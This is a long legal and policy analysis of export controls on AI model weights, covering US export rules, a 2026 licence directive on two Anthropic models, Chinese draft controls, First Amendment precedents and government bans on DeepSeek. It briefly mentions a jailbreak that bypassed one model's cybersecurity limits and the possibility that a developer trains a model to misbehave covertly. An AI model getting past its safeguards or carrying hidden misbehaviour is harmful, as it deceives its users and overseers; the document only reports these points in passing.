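Developers can use licences, vetting and technical locks to choose who receives their weights. A government can use export controls to forbid them from sending weights to people they would have accepted. Cremean (2026), in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes American export controls as federal rules that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology and information across borders. They can also restrict transfers to foreign people, wherever those people live.

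### How the American system works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of commercial technology that also has military uses. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its rules are in the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter has to determine what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it.

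Suppose an American company wants to send a university laboratory abroad the unpublished weights of a model it has trained. It first checks whether the regulations cover the weights and whether the weights are on a list of sensitive items. Each entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number, that determines where a licence is needed. No entry now covers model weights as such. An unlisted item can go to most countries without a licence, but the exporter still has to ask the other three questions.

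The next check is the destination. Even unlisted items generally need a licence for a few embargoed countries, such as Cuba and North Korea.

The company then checks whether the recipient is on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that exporters need a licence to supply, often for everything the regulations cover. If the laboratory belongs to the Harbin Institute of Technology, which is on the list, the company needs a licence and probably won't get one.

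Finally, the company considers how the item will be used, because some uses require a licence even if neither the item nor the recipient is on a list. These uses include work on weapons of mass destruction and, in certain countries, military intelligence.

The regulations make some exceptions for exports to US government agencies and cooperating governments, which in those cases face a looser standard than private recipients.

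### Exports inside the United States

An export can take place without anything leaving the country. If a company in Seattle gives controlled source code to an Indian engineer in the same office, the law treats this as an export to India, which lawyers call a deemed export.

The rule applies to a "foreign person", which broadly means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, though some refugees are exempt. About 96% of the world's population is foreign by this definition. A deemed export is treated as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An Iranian who becomes a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, and the rule stops applying if that person later becomes a US permanent resident.

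Nationality and residence status are easy to check from a passport or residence permit, but they are weak evidence of what someone will do with a model. A spy may have permanent residence, for example, and a British officer working with the Pentagon can still be a foreign person.

### Letters to one company

BIS can also impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company to inform it that a particular export now needs a licence. It calls this an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers. The letters are not public and often come before a published rule.

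A letter takes effect much faster than a new regulation. But other companies do not learn what the government considers dangerous, and a competitor can keep selling a similar product.

### The exclusion for published weights

Section 734.7 exempts most published technology and software from the regulations. An item counts as published when anyone can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on a public website is enough. The regulations' restrictions on country, recipient and use therefore do not apply to the export of published weights.

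An American company needs a licence to email unpublished weights to the university in Harbin, but not to post the same weights on a public website where the university can download them. The exclusion for published weights partly reflects American protections for free speech. It is also practical, since a licence requirement would do little to keep published files from anyone.

Gated releases fit the exclusion less clearly. If a developer rejects some applicants, or its licence forbids users to pass copies on, the weights are arguably not available to the public. A developer that vets recipients may therefore take on export-control duties that it could avoid by releasing the weights to everyone.

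The Commerce Department can narrow the exclusion for published information. In 2020, it kept control over certain computer files that machines can use to make firearms, even when someone has posted the files online. It could try something similar for a dangerous class of model weights, though the rule would face constitutional objections. It would not reach copies already abroad or equivalent foreign models.

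### What remains controllable before publication

Weights are easiest to control between the end of training and their first publication. During that time, sending them to a foreign partner, storing them in a foreign data centre or giving a copy to a foreign employee can count as exports. The government can require a licence for these transfers, and the company knows who is receiving the files.

The government can still choose who receives the weights at this stage. It might approve a Canadian hospital and refuse a Chinese military institute. An open release makes the weights available to everyone, so to keep them from one country, the government would have to prevent the company from publishing them at all.

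The exclusion can also give companies a perverse incentive to publish their weights. A company that needs licences to share its weights with ten foreign partners could avoid the paperwork by publishing them. Most companies would not give away an expensive model for this reason, but one already considering an open release might.

### The AI Diffusion rule

The United States briefly had a rule specifically for model weights. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion rule in January 2025, along with new limits on chip exports. It created a classification number, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations (individual calculations). A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to perform that many.

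The rule required a licence to export such weights anywhere in the world, with exceptions for many companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries. It exempted published weights, however much computing they took to train. The Commerce Department reasoned that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, and that the economic and social benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because a rival could download the stronger model.

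Gomes considers the exemption for open models a paradox, because it left most of the weights that foreigners could obtain outside the control. The exemption made more sense if the aim was to protect an American lead, because the most valuable weights were still under control as long as open models were well behind. Open models are now only about three months behind on Raschka's measure, so there would be less of a lead to protect. A strong Chinese release would also have freed any weaker American closed model from the rule.

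On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, Commerce announced that it would rescind it. The control on weights was therefore never properly tested. According to Just Security, the department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements.

### The directive of June 12, 2026

A year later, the Trump administration imposed a much broader restriction. On June 12, 2026, Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The restriction applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

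Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used the same underlying model. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Fable 5 had additional safeguards and was open to the general public, while Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went to a smaller group. The firm knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier AI model.

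The government was worried about a jailbreak that could bypass Fable 5's limits on cybersecurity work. Lawfare reported that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product before safety. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out, since the Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February.

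Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, even American citizens, to whom the rule did not apply. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

Customers' own obligations could also be complicated. Many companies had built Anthropic's models into coding tools, sales systems and automated agents. Greenberg Traurig warned that a foreign employee might reach a restricted model through one of these systems without logging in to Anthropic's website. To comply, a company would have to find every such connection and know the nationality of everyone who used it.

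### The legal basis for the letter

The directive was an "is informed" letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two weaknesses in the authority Commerce cited for the directive.

The letter relied on section 744.22, which covers exports for military-intelligence purposes to users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the letter required licences for foreigners of every nationality, including Danes, and did not identify any military-intelligence use.

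Commerce also relied on its power to set interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. That power fits a new AI model better, but it doesn't settle the more basic question of whether someone who uses a model on Anthropic's servers receives an export.

A user of the hosted models never receives the weights. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not enough. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that calling an ordinary answer from Fable a release of the model would be "a considerable stretch".

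Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on a very large number of its answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But BIS excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule. It does so even though a skilled engineer can sometimes use object code to reconstruct the source code, the instructions a programmer writes. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably should not make a chatbot's answer a release under that rule.

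The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, that some individual answers might be controlled technology, for instance if they contain information needed to build a controlled item. This avoids the dispute about release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But it would support controls only on particular answers, while the letter restricted all use of the models.

The Harvard Law Review essay also suggests that Anthropic might invoke the publication exclusion. That looks difficult, because Anthropic had made the service widely available but never published the weights.

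Downloadable weights raise fewer doubts about what counts as an export. According to the essay, access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. This would strengthen the letter's position on Anthropic employees who worked with the weights and on any foreigner who received a copy. Once a developer publishes the weights, however, the exclusion applies. Commerce therefore has its clearest authority over unpublished weights that a developer wants to send to someone.

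### How access returned

A company called Legion Legaltech filed the first known lawsuit against the directive in federal court on June 23. By July 1, the administration had lifted the controls, which had lasted nearly three weeks. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that the administration lifted them after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

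The article takes the reversal as evidence that the government could not sustain the restriction while similar models were available elsewhere. The reversal could also mean that the letter worked as pressure, since Anthropic accepted safeguards it had not used before. It did not settle whether Commerce had the power to issue the letter.

### What a nationality rule would require for downloads

Anthropic could not apply the order selectively, but it controlled the servers, so it complied by switching the models off for everyone. It switched them on again when the dispute ended. A developer that has already published its weights cannot switch off the copies other people have downloaded.

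Before releasing a model's weights, a developer could try to restrict access to Americans. An internet address would show roughly where an applicant was, but not their nationality, so the developer would need to see a passport or residence permit from every applicant. Even then, a single leak would let people of any nationality get the weights.

Another Just Security article, which opposes blanket bans on software exports, argues that identity checks of this kind would destroy the core of open access and hold back American innovation without doing much about foreign risks. It also points out that export controls do little about misuse at home, since a nationality test would not stop an American criminal.

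Nationality seems a poor criterion here under the earlier formula for the effects of exclusion. The excluded group contains nearly everyone in the world, so the share who would misuse the model is tiny and the lost benefit is very large. Excluding foreigners could still be justified if a single misuse might cause a catastrophe and no equivalent model existed, but then the developer would also have good reason not to give the weights to every American.

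For unpublished weights, where the developer can check each recipient, a narrow list of named military institutes is usually better than a broader control because it lets the government restrict a hostile army without placing the same restrictions on a Japanese hospital.

### Where export controls can still work

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights. He argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints", meaning stages of the supply chain that a few companies or countries control.

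Published weights are a poor chokepoint because anyone who has them can pass them on. Chips are a better one. In a 2025 paper supporting controls, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, lists chips as a chokepoint, along with the networks that link them, advanced memory and the know-how to build models. It believes restrictions on these can delay China's training and use of advanced AI and raise its costs.

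A country that downloads a model still needs chips to run it. If a three-trillion-parameter model uses half a byte for each parameter, its weights take 1.5 terabytes of memory. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 0.64 terabytes, so the model needs at least three such servers, or 24 chips. Serving many people at once takes far more chips.

Chip controls therefore limit how widely a country can use a downloaded model more than whether it can use one at all. An army would have little trouble getting 24 chips, far fewer than smugglers have already moved. Supplying every headquarters with the model or running thousands of automated attacks at once would be harder. Smaller models weaken this limit because they need less hardware for the same work.

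Renting chips abroad is another way around the controls. On November 16, 2026, BIS issued an interim rule on remote access by Chinese companies, according to *Unpacking the Remote Access Rule* from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Rented computing and hosted models are both easier to police than downloaded weights.

Know-how is harder to contain than chips, since engineers change jobs and publish papers. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that controls on digital goods have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods. The encryption program PGP, for example, spread abroad soon after its release in 1991, while American law still treated strong encryption as a munition.

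### Whether denial speeds up rivals

Some critics think export controls help the countries they are meant to hold back. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that three years of chip restrictions pushed China to build a cheaper, more self-sufficient AI industry. The gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during that time.

They also argue that foreign customers learned from the Fable directive not to rely on American services. The day after the letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under an open licence and advertised that companies anywhere could run it on their own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

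These releases show that competitors saw a chance to win customers, but not that the directive sped up anyone's research, because a company cannot train a leading model that quickly. The longer trend is more relevant. On OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models, the share of traffic going to Chinese open models rose from under 2% in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Most of this rise happened before the directive, and low prices probably explain much of it. OpenRouter's figures also exclude customers who deal directly with OpenAI or Anthropic.

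The argument about chips has a similar weakness, because China might have advanced even faster with unlimited access to American chips. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a news report, credits the chip controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, although Chinese companies are finding ways round them. But Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that after Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying them, to create demand for Chinese ones. By then, China was willing to accept some delay in return for independence from American chips.

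Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead, and he recommends combining narrow restrictions with domestic investment. This seems the best reading of the evidence on chips. For published weights, controls cause almost no delay, so the case for denying access is much weaker.

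A ban on foreign nationals could also deprive an American laboratory of the work of a substantial part of its staff for as long as the ban lasted. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, and that such a ban locks out most of their engineers. This overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, who do not count as foreign persons.

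### China's draft controls

China publishes most of the strongest open models, so its export rules now affect other countries' access more than American rules do. In June 2026, Chinese officials began private talks with AI companies about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes a range of options, from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Officials had not yet made a decision.

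On July 17, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, and some observers took this as a promise that open releases would continue. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi also called for security and "controllability" in the same speech. In August, Webster thought Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, wrote in July that Washington was also planning to restrict open models, partly by adding Chinese companies to the Entity List.

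The Chinese government's draft, published on October 16, would add 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of items that companies may not export or may export only with permission. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, the banned items would include AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure, and the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) adds that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws.

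Under the draft, foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, even if the models contained restricted technology. The controls would apply when a company transferred the technology or installed the model on servers abroad. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

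| Rule | Foreign use of a hosted model | Unpublished weights sent abroad | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US rules | Usually a service, not an export | Licence for some countries, recipients and uses | Exempt |
| AI Diffusion rule, rescinded | No licence for use alone | Licence for the largest closed models, with exceptions for allies | Exempt |
| Letter to Anthropic, lifted | Licence for every foreign person | Licence for every foreign person | Not relevant, since Anthropic had not published them |
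| China's draft | Exempt | Ban or licence for listed technologies | Exempt if already public |

China's approach to hosted models is almost the reverse of the June directive. The Chinese government would let foreigners use a service that a Chinese company can withdraw, but it wants a say before the company gives away the underlying technology. It is better to apply a control at that point, because the government can still influence what happens to the weights.

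Companies had to start registering certain overseas transfers on October 16, before the rules were final. On October 22, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models. The registration covered technology transfers, not permission to serve foreign customers.

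Open releases continued while the government considered the draft. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in October, and Moonshot published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The consultation closed on November 15, and the catalogue still appeared to be a draft in early December. Even so, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the proposal as a possible shift away from China's long support for open models.

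If Beijing kept China's best weights from foreigners, it could not let Chinese developers post them publicly, because copies would soon reach other countries. Chinese users too would have to rely on hosted access or vetted copies, and Chinese start-ups and universities would lose some of the benefits that have made the country's open models popular.

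## Free speech, discrimination and due process

A US rule against publishing weights would face a challenge under the Constitution's First Amendment, which bars the government from restricting freedom of speech. The amendment applies only to governments, so Meta can turn away an applicant for its weights without violating it.

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. A licence requirement for publishing weights would be a prior restraint if weights count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, wrote in October that it was still unclear whether they do. The closest precedents come from a 1990s dispute over encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the key can read them.

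### The investigation of Phil Zimmermann

American intelligence agencies did not want their foreign targets to have strong encryption, so the government required a licence to export it. Castro told NTIA that PGP, which the programmer Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, was much stronger than the export rules allowed. Zimmermann's lawyer said his client had given the program to friends but had never intentionally exported it, according to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*.

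*Federal Inquiry on Software Examines Privacy Programs*, a news report from September 1993, describes grand jury subpoenas for records on the international distribution of PGP. The subpoenas went to two companies, one that was already selling a version of PGP and one that planned to. Zimmermann risked a felony charge, but prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without saying why. One of them warned that the law had not changed and that anyone planning to put encryption online had "better check with the State Department first".

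Prosecutors never charged Zimmermann, so no court had to decide in his case whether publishing a program is speech. The spread of PGP is evidence that the export rules did not work, but it has no bearing on whether they were constitutional.

### What the courts held about source code

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. The department said he did, even for the academic paper that explained it. It dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued. The Commerce Department later took over the rules, which let people export code printed in a book but required a licence to put the same code on a disk or a public website.

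In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code also controls a computer, but Fletcher answered that this function does not remove the protection code would otherwise have as expression.

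The licensing system failed because officials could refuse any export they considered inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests. They also had no deadline once they referred an application to the President, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

The ruling was narrow. Fletcher expressed no opinion on object code. She also noted that a prior restraint may be lawful when publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country, but the government had not argued that it would. The dissenting judge thought that exporting encryption code is conduct, not speech, because most people want the code to encrypt things.

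The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but that panel never ruled. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) points out that the opinion therefore has no legal force, although other courts often cite it.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The ACLU of Ohio, which supported him, says in its case summary, *Junger v. Daley*, that he also feared the export rules might stop him from admitting foreign students to the course.

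Judge Martin (2000), in *Junger v. Daley*, wrote for the Sixth Circuit that the First Amendment protects source code, a ruling that still stands. He added that courts should consider what the code does when deciding how far the government may restrict it. Under intermediate scrutiny, the test he described, the government must have an important interest and show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule would directly reduce them. The government had just relaxed its rules, so Martin sent the case back without deciding whether national security justified the restrictions.

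Code that counts as protected speech can still be restricted. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

### Whether weights are speech

Chilson and Whitehair (2024), in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, argue that publishing weights is speech because weights, like object code, communicate information to a computer. They quote the trial judge in Bernstein's case, who in 1996 compared code to the paper roll in a player piano, which only the instrument reads. The comparison supports their argument, but the appeal judges relied on people's ability to read source code and did not rule on object code.

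Rozenshtein thinks weights are mainly instructions to a machine. A programmer can read source code and see how a program works, but even an expert learns nothing from a list of weights without a computer to run or analyse it. Snuffle's source code takes up fewer than four printed pages, while the weights of a three-trillion-parameter model would fill 600 million pages at 5,000 numbers per page.

He also uses an example from Orin Kerr, another law professor. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make padlocks speech. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also argues against First Amendment protection for weights.

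Weights have a weaker claim to free speech protection than source code under the reasoning in *Bernstein*, because nobody writes or reads them as text. They are more like scientific data, in that researchers publish them so that others can check their results. Rozenshtein allows that data may have some protection, but argues that people mostly use weights to run a model. That is probably true of most downloads, though not of researchers studying how a model works.

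A better argument for protection is based on what a language model produces. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that AI outputs are expressive like any other text. An article in Lawfare concludes that laws on language models regulate pure speech and should face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which discusses a California safety bill, calls the speech objection "quite weak".

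Courts have only begun to consider whether AI outputs are speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a mother's lawsuit over her son's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a Character.AI chatbot's words were speech. But she let the company assert its users' right to receive those words.

Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on weights might violate the rights of people who use the model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights. He adds that most people can use a hosted model instead. That argument was more convincing before the June 2026 export directive, which led Anthropic to switch off two hosted models for everyone. A hosted model is also a poor substitute for someone who needs to fine-tune the weights or keep records private.

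The purpose of a restriction could matter more than whether the law treats model weights as speech. A ban on models that can break into computer networks targets a function, but a ban on models that criticise the President targets a message and would probably face strict scrutiny, even if a court considered the weights themselves purely functional.

A court might also avoid deciding whether the First Amendment applies to restrictions on weights. When the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing the sale of TikTok in January 2025, it assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and found that the law passed intermediate scrutiny. If a court did the same with weights, the government would have to show that its restriction reduced a real harm. That would be difficult if people could download an equally capable Chinese model.

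### Foreign recipients and foreign staff

A rule that keeps weights only from foreigners can still restrict an American's speech. Fletcher treated the encryption rules as a burden on Bernstein's right to speak, whatever rights his foreign readers had. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations abroad have no First Amendment rights. A Chinese institute therefore could not bring a First Amendment claim, but an American who wanted to publish the weights could. A company that wants to privately sell unpublished weights to the institute has a weaker case, because it is not addressing the public.

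Nationality rules also create a problem for employers. US immigration law forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship against citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents when hiring or firing, unless another law requires them to. Export rules treat all these groups as US persons, so a laboratory does not need to hire only citizens to comply with them.

A company can break this law by being too careful about export controls. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that, as part of its export checks, it had required permanent residents to show foreign passports before starting work.

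Workers on temporary visas have less protection. If an engineer from India needs an export licence to handle certain weights, the laboratory can withhold them until the licence arrives. But federal law forbids discrimination by national origin, and a laboratory that refused everyone of Chinese descent, including American citizens, would break that law.

States have less freedom than the federal government to restrict foreigners' access to model weights. The Supreme Court usually defers to federal distinctions between citizens and foreigners, but applies strict scrutiny to most state laws that disadvantage foreign residents. A state ban on giving weights to foreign residents would be hard to defend.

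### What the government owes a listed party

Lists of named parties avoid penalising a whole nationality, but each name needs evidence. Three rulings in August 2026 tested the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", which bars the companies on it from certain government contracts.

- **WuXi AppTec**, a Chinese pharmaceutical services company, won a temporary block on its listing. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, reports that the judge found all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient.
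- **DJI**, the drone maker, stayed on the list. An appeals court rejected its due process claim but sent another part of the case back, according to McNabb (2026), in *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*.
- **Hesai**, which makes sensors for cars, won its appeal four days later. Akin's *James Tysse Named Litigator of the Week by The American Lawyer* (2026), an announcement by Hesai's lawyers, describes this as the first ruling that companies are entitled to due process before such a listing becomes final.

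Under *Hesai*, the government must normally notify a company before listing it, disclose the unclassified evidence and let the company respond in writing. It can act first if it shows a specific need for urgency, such as the risk that a suspected terrorist group will move its money.

Anthropic relied on the same principle against the Department of War, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to lift its bans on military use of its models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it due process.

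The case shows why a chance to reply is useful. The department warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter its models during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access the models once the department had installed them. The company learned the basis for the label only after it sued, so it had no earlier chance to correct the mistake.

The law behind the label also required a written finding that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. The Secretary of War had asserted this, but the judge found no sign that anyone had considered alternatives. She accepted that courts should defer to the government on national security and that the department could choose another supplier. The ruling protected Anthropic's criticism of the government but did not decide whether model weights are speech.

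The Entity List, which matters more for exports of weights, gives listed parties less protection. A committee of officials can add a party by majority vote, usually without warning, but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. A listed party can ask for removal in writing. The 2018 export control law also exempts most of these decisions from the usual court review of agency actions, leaving mainly constitutional claims. A foreign company with a substantial American business might try to rely on *Hesai*, but a Chinese military institute with no presence in the United States probably has no due process rights.

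### Information exempt from sanctions

The Treasury Department can separately forbid Americans to deal with sanctioned people and countries. Most sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Congress amended the act in 1988 to exempt "information or informational materials", and in 1994 extended the exemption to every format and medium. In 2020 two federal judges relied on the exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

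Weights might qualify for the exemption, since the law's list of examples is open-ended and includes CD-ROMs. But nearly all the examples are things that people read, watch or listen to, so the dispute about function also applies here. Treasury's rules commonly deny the exemption to software that is subject to export controls, but published weights generally fall outside those controls and so should not be affected.

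Treasury normally limits the exemption to works that already exist, so it would not cover fine-tuning a model to order for a sanctioned bank. The exemption also limits only the President's sanctions powers, so the Commerce Department could still use the 2018 export control law.

### The European test

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". A government may restrict this freedom if the restriction has a clear basis in law, serves an aim such as national security, and is necessary in a democratic society.

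The European Court of Human Rights applies Article 10 to the means of spreading information as well as its content. In 2012 it ruled against Turkey, which had blocked all of Google Sites because of one page, cutting off a student's academic website. The Turkish courts had not considered a narrower block. A government that blocked all of Hugging Face to suppress one model would face the same objection. The court has not ruled on model weights, but under its approach, whether a restriction was proportionate would probably matter more than whether weights are speech.

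### Conditions a restriction would have to meet

These precedents suggest how a government could write a restriction with a reasonable chance of surviving in an American court.

| Condition | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Specific evidence of harm | Intermediate scrutiny, as in *Junger* | Settled for restrictions on speech |
| Narrow scope | Intermediate and strict scrutiny | Settled for restrictions on speech |
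| Stated criteria for refusal | Supreme Court rulings applied in *Bernstein* | Settled for licences to speak |
| A quick decision and court review | The same line of rulings | Settled for licences to speak |
| Notice and a chance to reply | *Hesai* and the Anthropic case | Decided for two Pentagon powers, open for the Entity List |
| An expiry date | Policy argument | Proposal |

The first four conditions bind the government only if courts treat publishing weights as speech. Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, told NTIA that the government might need to tailor its rules on open models to satisfy the First Amendment. Including these protections is a small burden compared with having a court strike down the whole system.

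A rule that let officials block any release "contrary to foreign policy interests" would have the same fault as the export rules in *Bernstein*. A legally safer rule would name a capability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, and specify a test for it. Officials would have perhaps 30 days to decide, and the developer could then challenge the decision in court.

The speech rulings limit how long officials may take to decide on a licence, but they do not require every restriction to expire. The case for an expiry date is practical, because open models are only months behind closed ones and the evidence for a restriction can soon be out of date. If a restriction lapsed after six months unless officials renewed it, they would have to check whether people could already download an equivalent model.

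## Rules on which open models governments and firms may use

A government can restrict which models its employees use and what it buys without stopping anyone from publishing a model. These restrictions raise fewer constitutional problems than a ban on publication. Several governments have adopted them, mostly against Chinese models. The rules are strictest for government devices and looser for contractors. Almost none apply to critical infrastructure or other private businesses.

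### Three ways to use the same model

The risk to users' data depends on who runs a DeepSeek model. The company's own app and hosted service send every question to DeepSeek, which stores personal data in China, according to its privacy policy. Customers of an American host such as Fireworks have to trust that host instead. An agency that runs the weights itself doesn't have to send its data to anyone.

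Running a model locally still leaves some risks. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) mentions a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers, a popular program for running models, that could let a malicious configuration file run code on the user's computer. The model's developer could also have trained it to misbehave in ways that are hard to notice.

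A ban on the app protects data, but a ban on the weights needs a different justification, such as distrust of the model's behaviour or fear of depending on its developer. Many rules do not make clear whether they are meant to ban the app or the weights.

### Government devices

Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices on January 31, 2025, and New York and Virginia followed within two weeks. Those two states' orders concern the DeepSeek app, so they stop an employee from typing a citizen's tax details into it, but they do not clearly stop an agency from running the model's weights on its own server.

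No federal law bans DeepSeek from all federal devices the way a 2022 law banned TikTok. Representative Josh Gottheimer proposed such a ban in February 2025 and a broader bill in October 2026. In the meantime, some departments, including Commerce, told their staff not to use DeepSeek.

The Pentagon has a stricter rule. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, reproduced by AGORA, gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to order the removal of any AI "developed by" DeepSeek or High Flyer, the hedge fund that owns it. Because the ban depends on who developed the AI, it covers weights on an isolated Pentagon server as well as the app on a phone.

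For other Chinese developers, the act only requires the Secretary to "consider" issuing similar guidance. The mandatory part of the section covers only DeepSeek, High Flyer and companies that High Flyer supports or partly owns, although Legis1, a site that tracks legislation, describes the section as a ban on covered AI from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The Pentagon may still use Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi unless the Secretary decides otherwise.

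The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for scientific research, national security testing, military operations or mission-critical work. Another section of the act requires the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems.

Australia ordered its federal departments in February 2025 to remove DeepSeek's "products, applications and web services". The order does not mention downloaded weights, though they might count as a product. The Czech Republic banned DeepSeek from its state administration in July 2025. The accompanying warning from its cybersecurity agency does not apply to DeepSeek's open models if the user can inspect the code and runs the models locally, without contact with the company's servers. Operators of Czech critical infrastructure must consider the warning in their risk assessments.

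### Government contractors

Section 1532 also forbids contractors to use DeepSeek's AI on Pentagon contracts. The law firm Freshfields notes that the act has a similar ban for intelligence contracts, and that companies will have to investigate who developed and owns the AI they use. A contractor can still use DeepSeek in work for other customers. The 2019 law against Huawei equipment was harsher because it also stopped agencies from hiring most companies that relied on the equipment anywhere in their business.

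The act does not address modified DeepSeek models. If an American start-up fine-tuned one into a coding assistant and sold it under its own name, a defence contractor might not know that the assistant was based on a DeepSeek model. Even if the contractor knew, its lawyers could argue about whether DeepSeek or the start-up had "developed" the assistant.

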